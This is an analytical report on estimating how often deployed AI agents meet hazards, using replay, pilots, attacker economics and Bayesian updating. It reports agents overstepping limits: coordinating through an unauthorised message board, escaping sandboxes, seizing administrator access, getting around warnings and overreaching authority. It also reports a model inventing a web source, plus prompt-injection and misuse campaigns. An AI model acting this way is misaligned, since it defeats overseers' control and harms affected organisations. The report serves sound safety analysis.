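Exposure can also increase greatly while the median run length stays the same. If one run in 1,000 has 2,000 steps and the rest have 20, the long runs account for 9% of all steps. If the long runs become ten times as common, they account for half of all steps and the total number of steps rises by about 80%, but the median is still 20.

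Approvals changed most clearly with users' experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users were still watching, since they interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. People who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions, which could explain some of the difference in approvals.

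Supervision also decreased as tasks got harder. Among tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, 13% had no sign of human involvement when the task was very simple, compared with 33% when it was highly complex. Harder tasks may therefore bring new situations and less supervision at the same time. Claude stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which partly compensates for the reduced supervision.

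Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic released new models in those months and its staff gained experience, so these figures don't separate the two causes.

Giving two models the same tasks shows how their behavior differs. In replays of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol took more severe actions, while GPT-6 Astra searched for credentials more. OpenAI also found that, on a set of very difficult hacking problems, Sol speculated about other agents and how to contact them in 43% of sampled runs, while Astra did so in under 4%. Astra is the more capable model, so greater ability doesn't always make an agent stray further from its task.

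Users may also be slow to take advantage of what a model can do. When Anthropic published its measurements in February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's working time was about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a human would need, so the two aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, exposure can keep growing long after a launch as users give the model more autonomy. Eight-hour Codex jobs grew rapidly in early 2026, which fits this pattern, although OpenAI also released new models in those months.

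A later Anthropic report, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, puts average use at 20 hours per user per week. At that level of use, hazardous situations would add up quickly even if their hourly rate stayed constant.

### The Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 shows how far agents can stray from their assigned work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it happened during internal tests of how well models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had left out safeguards that protect its customers in order to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

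OpenAI based its published forecasts on traffic that did not include work like this. Its chat forecast for Sol came from ChatGPT conversations, and its coding forecast came from tasks that staff gave to coding agents. The research model had no launch forecast because no launch was planned. The breach therefore doesn't show that the forecasts for Sol were wrong. The tests also ran without OpenAI's misalignment monitors, which covered most of its staff's coding.

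The agents set up an unauthorised message board and mostly discussed very hard problems there. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems discussed on the board, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to appear there as any other. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to reason, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products offer. This is evidence against a constant, independent hazard at each step, although the effects of difficulty and length are hard to separate.

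The agents also found new uses for an internal service that OpenAI had given them for installing software packages. They turned it into both the message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI believes that the habit of contacting other agents came from training in which models had an official tool for working together. The habit persisted in tests without that tool.

A shared channel makes the risks of separate runs depend on each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a shared board between 7 and 13 July. Suppose each of 1,200 agents had a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its environment. If they worked alone, an average of 1.2 agents would succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%, and if that agent tells the others, all 1,200 are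 in a hazardous situation.

Agents can also leave hazards for later agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a different internal model that found security material left by earlier agents and used it to gain administrator access. A test that started in a clean environment would not have included that situation.

The earliest signs came from much more ordinary work. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet task that relied on linked files, but it had no internet access. It kept looking for a way around the block and wrote a file to the package service while doing so. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Customers also assign tasks with broken links and missing files, so the situation that led to this behavior can also arise outside hacking tests.

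Customers' agents may behave very differently in that situation. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest problems, with a decoy target nearby. Sol, without production safeguards, went after the decoy in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Both results concern failure rates, not how often customers assign impossible tasks.

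### Incident counts that grew as companies searched

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts, according to SecurityWeek. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that the review had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

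Anthropic then expanded its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The rates differ because of which transcripts Anthropic included, and neither describes ordinary use. A developer relying on known incidents in June would have counted none, although the January incident was already about five months old.

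Other organisations' tests add cases that may not appear in a developer's own logs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case AISI reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas in Anthropic's first three cases the access came from a misconfiguration.

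OpenAI also published six more reports in September, none with significant consequences, according to The Standard. In one, a model answered a question by creating a document on the internet and citing it as a source. Outside researchers had uncovered the wiki incident, which happened on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover these events. Public counts therefore depend heavily on what companies look for and choose to publish, so a rising count is weak evidence that agents are meeting more hazards.

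### What OpenAI tested before launching dots

OpenAI's dots combine most of the changes that make old logs less useful. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, follows up by email, text message and Slack, and often passes work to other agents. It may also act without a new request, which leaves no final user message to start a replay from. For a dot, exposure is probably better measured per hour or day of running than per task.

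The appendix on dots that OpenAI added to the Astra card on 29 September 2026 contains many tests of their behavior, but no forecast of how often customers' dots would meet hazardous situations. Its most relevant test gave a dot a series of related tasks in which the limits of its authority often changed without the user saying so. Monitors flagged moderate overreach, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches.

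If every task had the same independent chance of being flagged, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 14% over twelve. The observed rate was 19.7%, which suggests that the risk per task grows as work accumulates, but ruling out chance would take nearly 500 runs of each length.

Another test changed a dot's permissions or the scope of its task partway through. The dot responded correctly in 45 of 49 runs, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. The 95% interval for its failure rate is about 3% to 19%. OpenAI put one change into every run, so the test doesn't measure how often such changes happen in real use. When a dot works at a company for months, employees will leave and projects will end, which can change what the dot is allowed to do.

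OpenAI also gave Astra simulated deadlines of up to a year, with a clock and the ability to wait. When a warning blocked its way, Astra tried to get around it in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute budget and 15.0% with a one-year budget. OpenAI concludes that the time budget makes little difference, but cautions that the model may have engaged less with the task in the one-year runs. The simulated year also lacked the emails, requests and staff changes of a real one, so the test leaves out most of the extra exposure that comes with working longer.

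Recordings of OpenAI's own staff using dots were the nearest thing to a record of real situations. OpenAI used them to test a reviewing model. It could also have counted the hazardous situations per day of running, which would have given customers and outside researchers a starting point, even though its staff are unrepresentative.

### When the old record is still a good guide

Many launches change the situations much less than this. In OpenAI's chat study, using the new model's conversations instead of the old model's changed GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Run lengths in Anthropic's data changed smoothly, which also suggests that people don't start working differently on the day a new model arrives. The old record is therefore most useful for the first weeks after an upgrade that doesn't change the tools, permissions or approval settings.

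It becomes less useful as users gain experience, and much less useful when the product changes. Williams and colleagues list other causes of drift unrelated to the model, including world events, seasons, new connectors from other companies, and privacy rules that change which conversations a developer may replay.

Good results in chat don't carry over to agents either. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecast that Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. But the same card reports more severe actions in coding and advises users to supervise the agent, particularly over long runs.

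A developer can check how much the old logs leave out by taking tasks from a pilot of the new agent and looking for similar tasks in the logs that involved the same tools and permissions. When hazardous situations are rare, even a small share of missing tasks can change the estimate substantially. For example, suppose the old logs give a frequency of 0.1%. If 0.1% of the new agent's tasks have no counterpart in the logs and all of them are hazardous, the actual frequency is about 0.2%, double the estimate.

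### Filling in the missing situations

A developer can partly address this by listing every combination of tool and permission that the new agent has and the old one lacked. Ten tools with three permission levels each make 30 combinations and 405 pairs across different tools. Adding four more tools raises those totals to 42 and 819. Since nobody can test them all thoroughly, a developer could start with pairs in which one tool can access something valuable and the other can delete, spend or send.

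The list can set upper limits on frequencies, though it doesn't give the frequencies themselves. If only 2% of tasks will have both a customer database and an email account connected, a leak that needs both is possible in at most 2% of tasks. Pilot settings can supply that share, and experts can estimate the rest. The main weakness is that a list describes only the intended uses of tools. A list for OpenAI's test environment would probably have included the package service as a way to install software, not as a way for agents to talk to each other.

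Old logs also show where the previous agent had to stop. In Anthropic's data, 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own were to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access. A successor that already has that access will continue past those points, so they are good places to look for new hazards. Training logs can help too, since OpenAI's contained signs of the message board two months before the breach.

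Another remedy is to replay old tasks with the new tools attached. Suppose a developer gives the new agent a simulated email account in 50,000 recorded coding tasks. The agent sends an email in 400 of them, and in 20 it has to guess which of several people the user meant. The situation frequency for familiar work is therefore 0.04%, which counts hazards that arise only because the agent chose to use email.

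This method misses what people will ask for once they know that the agent can send email. If such requests make up a fifth of tasks after launch, and 1% of them are ambiguous in this way, the overall frequency is

0.8 × 0.04% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.23%

or about six times the replayed figure. The simulator also has no recorded responses from the new tool, and the address book it invents may be tidier than a real one. A small pilot with the email tool can reveal some of the new requests and show how untidy real address books are. It will reveal much less about people who set out to make the agent do harm, because they can search for the combinations that the developer overlooked.

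## People who misuse or attack the agent and adapt to it

Attackers try more often when an agent is easier to fool, whereas shop owners won't misremember a machine's name more often if the agent gets worse at checking with them. The frequency of attacks depends on what attackers expect to gain, and therefore on the agent's abilities, popularity and defences. A new defence can change how often the agent is attacked as well as how often it fails when attacked, so a developer can't safely estimate the two rates separately and multiply them.

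Some users misuse the agent, for example to break into a company's network. Other people attack somebody else's agent, often by prompt injection.

### A small model of the attacker's choice

Imagine attackers who email hidden instructions to people whose agents read their mail. Each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth V dollars to the attacker. The expected gain per attempt is

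pV − c

Suppose attackers make ten attempts a month for every dollar they expect to gain per attempt, and none if they expect no gain. If a successful attack is worth $1,000 (V), each attempt costs $20 (c) and the chance of success is 8% (p), the expected gain is $60, so they make 600 attempts a month and 48 succeed. If a new defence halves p to 4%, the expected gain falls to $20, attempts fall to 200 and successes fall to 8. A developer who assumed there would still be 600 attempts would have forecast 24 successes, three times the actual number. Halving p again would reduce the expected gain to zero and stop the attacks.

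Attempts fall by more than half because the defence halves the attacker's expected income but not the cost. The cost has a negligible effect when the payoff is very large. For a spy who values a success at $1 million, the expected gain would fall by almost exactly half, from $79,980 to $39,980.

Attackers can also switch to another route. If instructions hidden in shared documents succeed 5% of the time, at the same cost and payoff, the gain is $30, which is less than the gain from email before the defence but more than the gain after it. Attackers who always choose the most profitable route would abandon email and make 300 attempts through documents, of which 15 would succeed. A monitor that covered only email would miss all of these attempts.

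New abilities can cancel out a better defence. If the agent gets a payment tool and a successful attack becomes worth $3,000, the gain at p = 4% is $100. Attackers then make 1,000 attempts and succeed 40 times, nearly as often as before the defence. The agent's popularity has a similar effect, because a web page with hidden instructions costs the same to write however many agents read it.

Not all attackers calculate like this. Some are pranksters or researchers, and someone set on one victim may keep trying until an attack works. For that attacker, halving p from 8% to 4% would double the average number of attempts, from 12.5 to 25. The model therefore can't forecast attacks by itself, but it shows why an old attack count may not apply to an agent with new defences.

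### Attack success and attack frequency

Developers can measure attack success before launch by attacking the agent themselves. OpenAI reports a Gray Swan test of GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 selected prompt injections covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all the scenarios were equally hard and the attempts independent, about 0.6% of single attempts would succeed against Astra and 2.1% against Sol.

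Like the tests before the Claude for Chrome pilot, this one doesn't measure how many attempts customers' agents will face. The measured improvement also depends on the attacks used. In OpenAI's automated tests of injections from third-party content, the success rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's attacks, the rate per attempt fell by a factor of about 3.5 under the same assumptions. OpenAI also used an automated attacker from its testing programme to train Astra, which may explain part of the difference.

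Gray Swan's attacks came from contests held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so the contestants could not have tuned them to Astra. Real attackers can study an agent and adjust their attacks to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well on fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the 50% would not apply to all cases.

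So a success rate from a fixed test is best treated as an estimate for the first days after launch. In the email example, a fixed test that gave p = 2% would imply no attacks. If attackers then found a method that worked 6% of the time, they would make 400 attempts a month and succeed 24 times. Others could copy the method without having to find it themselves, so attacks may come in bursts.

### How common prompt injection is

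Researchers have begun to count prompt injections on public web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million addresses searched. Targeted searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

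Many of these injections were not malicious. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 to identify AI bots, while about 1,500 were meant to manipulate reputations. Site operators wrote about 80% of the injections. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, because a list of phrases can miss disguised or non-English instructions and the crawl may under-represent pages that require a login.

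An agent that read 20 randomly chosen pages per task would meet an injection in about 0.016% of tasks, or 1,600 times a day if it did ten million tasks a day. But agents don't choose pages at random, and injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common beyond the top 100,000. An agent that searches obscure shops may therefore meet more injections than an agent that reads major newspapers. A developer could improve the estimate by weighting sites by how often the predecessor visited them. The crawl also doesn't measure injections in private email.

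Google compared several snapshots of the same public web archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the injections it saw were unsophisticated, and many looked like pranks or experiments. Google published the percentage without the underlying counts, and the archive leaves out most social media. Google expects attacks to increase as agents become more valuable targets (V in the model) and attackers use AI to lower their costs (c).

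Attacks on coding agents can be spread unevenly across projects. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million problem reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for text that the site hides from human readers but that agents receive. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen of the 43 were aimed at projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied how it worked. The average rate would therefore be a poor estimate for an agent that works on a well-known project.

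Hidden text addressed to AI more than doubled between June and September 2026, from 7.0 to 15.4 cases per million new items, but most of the growth came from projects leaving notes for their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, and 11 of the June attacks came from one account on one day. A developer who tracked only the total would have wrongly concluded that attacks were surging. Automatic labels would also have misled the developer, because manual review confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that a language model labelled as attacks. The study excluded attacks in visible text and in private projects, and it covered only some comments.

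### What threat reports count

The main public evidence of misuse by an agent's own users comes from the cases that AI companies catch. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September that year and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

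A developer could count this as one campaign, 30 targets or thousands of requests. The operators split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, so a grader that read single requests might have counted none of them as misuse. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, not what similar groups were doing with other companies' models. The case shows that such misuse happens, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often.

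Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. Anthropic chose the most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, so the number of cases doesn't measure how common misuse is. In one case that shows how quickly attackers can adapt, a suspected Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, to rebuild it until it was no longer detected.

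In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The share can also rise without any increase in the number of riskier accounts. For instance, 100 such accounts would go from 33% to 56% of the total if the number of low-risk accounts fell from 200 to 80.

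OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. OpenAI could not verify what the people behind them did outside its products. The company also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams, so most conversations counted as being about scams would come from people trying to protect themselves.

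Some of the attackers used several companies' models, a pattern that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes. This shows that attackers could switch easily, though it doesn't prove that better defences at one company drive them to another. A fall in one developer's count of misuse may therefore not mean less misuse overall.

Attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems can follow different trends. In February, Google (2026) said it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced state-type groups, although private companies often tried to copy its models' abilities. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said attackers' use of AI was reaching an industrial scale. The tracker draws on incident response work, activity on Google's Gemini models and the group's own research, so it probably misses attackers who use other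 models against victims who don't ask Google for help.

### Whether attacks have a probability

The formula for expected harm multiplies situation frequency, failure rate and severity. US officials used a similar formula, threat × vulnerability × consequence, to decide which sites to protect from terrorists. Louis Anthony Cox argued in a 2008 article in the journal *Risk Analysis* that the US formula ignores correlations between its terms, that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that the resulting scores don't show where to spend money on defence.

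The correlation problem applies to agents too. Suppose half of an agent's customers have weak settings and face nine attacks a month each, and each attack has a 10% chance of success. The other half have strong settings and face one attack a month each, with a 2% chance of success. Multiplying the average number of attacks (five) by the average success rate (6%) gives 0.30 successful attacks per customer per month. The true average is 0.46, because attackers concentrate on the customers with weak settings.

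A correct calculation for each group would fix this error, but the attack counts would still change when the defences changed. *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, a 2009 article by David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks, deals with this by modelling the attacker's decision. The defender lists the attacker's options, costs, payoffs and beliefs, with a probability distribution for whatever is unknown, then simulates many possible attackers and works out what each would choose. The share who attack is the estimated probability of an attack, and the defender can recalculate it for each defence.

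In the email example, the developer may not know what a success is worth to an attacker. Suppose it considers $250, $500, $1,000 and $2,000 equally likely, and an attempt still costs $20. At a success rate of 8%, attacking is profitable at three of the four values, so the probability of an attack is 75%. It falls to 50% at a success rate of 4%, and to 25% at 2%. If 1,000 potential attackers each decided once whether to attack, the expected number of successes at these three rates would be 60, 20 and 5.

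The number of people who attack depends on the success rate they believe in. If a defence cuts the actual rate from 8% to 4% but attackers haven't noticed, 750 of them will still attack and 30 will succeed, rather than the 20 who would succeed if they had noticed. The full benefit of a defence may therefore take time to appear.

Cox's objection about subjective numbers also applies to this method, because somebody has to guess the payoffs and beliefs. But these guesses are more specific, and the developer can check some of them against evidence, such as the price of stolen accounts. The method is probably more useful for comparing defences than for forecasting the number of attacks.

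Guru and colleagues calculate a risk score instead of estimating a probability. They add up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact, because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was absent. For example, an inexperienced user who accidentally makes a dangerous program would score zero for intent but still deserve attention. The score helps defenders decide whom to investigate, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

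### What a developer can estimate before launch

A developer can make a separate forecast for each way attackers might respond. In the email example, the old agent faced 600 attempts a month, 8% of which succeeded, and a fixed test of the new agent gives a success rate of 4%.

| Attackers' response | Success rate | Value of a success | Attempts per month | Successes per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
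| Many give up | 4% | $1,000 | 200 | 8 |
| They carry on as before | 4% | $1,000 | 600 | 24 |
| They find a way round the defence | 8% | $1,000 | 600 | 48 |
| They find a way round it, and the agent can now make payments | 8% | $3,000 | 2,200 | 176 |

Successes might fall to a sixth of the old number or nearly quadruple, and a single forecast would hide that range. The developer could plan its monitoring for the last row and delay the payment tool if it could not handle that many successes. A restricted preview would narrow the range only a little, because it keeps most attackers out.

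The developer can also decide before launch which early signs to count. Blocked attempts give an earlier warning than successes, just as counts of hazardous situations do in a pilot. Counting separate sources is better than counting attempts, since one account can produce a burst like the one on GitHub in June. If the old agent met injections from an average of 20 independent sources a week, the chance of 30 or more in a given week would be only about 2%. Attackers copy one another, so false alarms would be more common than that, but reading 30 attempts takes little time. An attempt that names a tool only the new agent has would deserve attention even if it were the only one that week. A sudden fall in the count also needs checking, because attackers may have changed route or learned to evade the monitor.

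Each estimate should have an expiry date. If malicious web injections kept growing at the rate Google measured, an estimate would be too low by a factor of 1.5 after just over four months and by a factor of 2 after seven and a half months. Other channels may need different dates, since attacks on GitHub showed no clear trend. Giving older data less weight can account for gradual growth, but not for a sudden change. If somebody publishes a way round the agent's defences, the developer should discard the old success rate that day and test again.

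## Combining expert estimates, pilot counts and early records

By the end of a pilot, a developer may have separate estimates from experts, replay and the pilot itself of how often the agent will meet a given situation. Bayesian updating can combine them. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the rate based on what the developer knew beforehand, and updates it with each new count to produce a *posterior*.

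### Adding up events and exposure

Let λ be the number of hazardous situations per thousand tasks. A convenient prior for λ is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

Statisticians call a the shape and b the rate parameter, and the mean is a/b. If situations arise independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of k situations in t thousand tasks is proportional to λ^k e^(−tλ). Multiplying the two expressions gives

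λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+t)λ)

This is another gamma distribution. To get it, the developer only has to add the number of events, *k*, to the prior's shape, *a*, and the exposure, *t*, to its rate parameter, *b*. The prior has the same weight as a record of *a* events in *b* thousand tasks.

Suppose the hazard is a request to delete something the agent can't find. The experts' answers fit a gamma distribution with shape 1.5 and rate parameter 0.5, which has a mean of 3 per 1,000 tasks and a 95% range of 0.2 to 9.3. In replay, the developer counts 40 such situations in 50,000 tasks, but gives these data a tenth of full weight because they come from the predecessor's users. The pilot adds 9 situations in 3,000 tasks.

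| Evidence | Events | Thousands of tasks | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Replay, at one tenth | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Pilot | 9 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 14.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |

The weight given to replay largely decides the answer:

| Weight on replay | Estimate per 1,000 | 95% range | Situations a day at ten million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 to 5.1 | 30,000 |
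| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 11,000 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.7 to 1.2 | 9,400 |

The expert estimates have much less influence here. Doubling their mean from 3 to 6 per 1,000, with the same shape, would raise the combined estimate only from 1.71 to 1.76. They would have more influence for a hazard that had never appeared in replay or the pilot.

The narrow range in the last row is misleading because it assumes that replay and the pilot measure the same rate. If the pilot's true rate were 0.8 per 1,000, only about one pilot in 1,200 would contain nine or more situations. The calculation also assumes that the sources are independent. If the experts had seen the replay results before answering, the developer would be counting the same evidence twice.

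### Choosing the discount

Medical statisticians face a similar choice when they reuse data from an earlier trial. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the example of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial formally included data from a phase 2 trial.

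A common tool is the *power prior*, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* explains that a power of 0 ignores the old data and a power of 1 uses them in full. Raising λ^k e^(−tλ) to the power 0.1 divides both k and t by ten, as the example did with replay.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the best power. For a single unknown rate, it is

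weight = 1 / (2ND + 1)

where N is the number of old observations and D measures how much the old and new distributions differ, per observation. For Poisson counts with an old rate r and a new rate s per task, D = r ln(r/s) − r + s. Applied to the 50,000 replayed tasks, the formula gives these weights:

| True rate compared with replay's | Best weight | Most that any number of replayed tasks can be worth |
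|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as high | 0.41 | 35,000 new tasks |
| 1.5 times | 0.12 | 6,600 |
| 2 times | 0.04 | 2,000 |
| 3 times | 0.01 | 700 |

The last column shows that if the new agent's rate is twice the replayed one, even a billion replayed tasks are worth no more than 2,000 of the new agent's own. The weights are approximate because the derivation relies on large samples and the discounted replay contains only about five events. But Reznik shows that doubling the best weight makes the estimate only slightly worse, so a developer needs only a rough idea of how much the two rates differ. Giving full weight to a large, incompatible record is far worse than having no old record.

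Nobody knows the difference before launch, so the most natural way to guess it is from past forecast errors. The median error of 1.5 in OpenAI's chat forecasts would justify a weight of 0.12, close to the tenth in the example. But the median doesn't show how large the worst errors were, and five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two. In Reznik's formula, the penalty for using old data is proportional to D, so the developer should average D over past forecasts. If three-quarters of them had been too low by a factor of 1.5 and the rest by a factor of 3, the weight would fall to 0.04 and the estimate would rise to 2.2 per 1,000. Errors may also be larger for agents than for chat, because agents' tasks are harder to replay.

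Discounting the old record gives it less weight but doesn't correct a consistent underestimate. If replayed rates have typically been two-thirds of the real rate, the developer should first multiply the new replayed rate by 1.5, then discount the record for the remaining uncertainty.

A developer needs records of several past launches to treat the weight as one more unknown and estimate it from data. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that with enough data, the estimated weight goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but doesn't go to one when they agree perfectly. *Power priors for replication studies* (2022) likewise shows that a single pair of studies, however precise, reveals very little about the right weight.

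A *hierarchical model* uses such records directly. It treats each release's rate as a draw from a common distribution and estimates how much the rates vary. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* gives the formula for the simplest case, in which the prior for a new study has variance

2τ² + σ²

Here τ² is the variance between studies and σ² is the old study's sampling variance. On a logarithmic scale, a count of 40 events has a sampling variance of about 1/40, or 0.025. If forecast rates differ from real rates by a median factor of 1.5, and the errors are roughly normal on that scale, the variance between studies is about 0.36. The two variances add up to about 0.386, which is the sampling variance of a count of about 2.6 events, so the 40 events from replay get a weight of about 0.06.

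A *robust mixture* can drop the old data when they conflict with the new. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes it as an average of a prior based on the old record and a vague prior, where the weight on the vague prior is the probability, fixed in advance, that the old and new data will conflict. In the example, the developer could give a 50% chance to the experts' prior alone and 50% to the experts plus replay at full weight. Nine situations in the pilot are about 42 times as likely under the experts' prior alone, so the chance that replay applies falls to about 2%, and the estimate is 2.9 per 1,000. If the pilot had contained three situations, that chance would have risen to 73% and the estimate would have been 0.95 per 1,000.

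So the same evidence can give 1.7 or 2.9, depending on the method. The mixture is safer when the old record might be irrelevant, but it relies on the pilot, whose users aren't representative either. Before accepting its answer, the developer should read the nine cases. If six came from one person, the conflict is weak evidence about replay. The developer should choose the method before seeing the results, as with the rule for combining experts' estimates. In medicine, the FDA's guidance encourages companies to specify and justify such choices in advance, according to *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* by Wilson, Mortillo and Sankaran.

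### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Developers usually believe that a new agent is safer than the old one, and they may want the old agent's good record to count in the new one's favour. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much such a record should count for safety software, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. They assume that the replacement does the same job in the same environment, that it has the same chance of failing on each demand, independently of the others, and that the assessor has some stated confidence that it is no worse than the old system.

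Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, doesn't require a complete prior. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the worst result. For example, an assessor might be 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is

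1 − (0.90 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.001) = 0.111

or 11%, because the two doubts together leave an 11% chance of a system that always fails. Ten clean tests reduce this to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. However, no number of clean tests can bring it below 0.1%, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. "No worse" may mean "exactly as good", and the assessor has claimed nothing better than one failure in 1,000 for the old system. Getting below that limit requires stronger evidence about the old system.

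Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's failure-rate distribution as the prior for the new one. This prior is too optimistic once clean tests come in, even though it looks cautious when the new system is certainly no worse than the old. In one of their examples, the old system's expected rate is about one failure in 1,000 demands. After 100,000 clean tests of the replacement, the worst-case rate is 2.6 per 100,000, while reusing the old distribution gives 0.9. A replacement for a bad system may have improved just enough to pass the tests, and the old distribution gives too little probability to that case.

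These results apply more directly to how often an agent fails than to how often it meets hazardous situations, because they assume that the environment stays the same. Littlewood and colleagues note that the same mathematics should also apply when a system moves to a new environment that is believed to be no more demanding. They cite the guidance platform that engineers reused from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5 as a case where that belief was wrong. A developer who gives an agent new tools and longer tasks would have trouble justifying the same belief.

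Confidence that a new system is at least as safe as the old one also depends on what was changed. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. Apart from unlikely design mistakes, the new system fails only where the old one would have failed, which supports very high confidence. Fixing known defects supports less, because fixes sometimes introduce new faults, and the right level depends on how often similar fixes have made things worse. By this reasoning, a developer who keeps the same model and adds a classifier that can only block actions has a strong claim that the failure rate won't rise, while a developer who retrains the model has a much weaker one.

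### What a driverless car's record earns its successor

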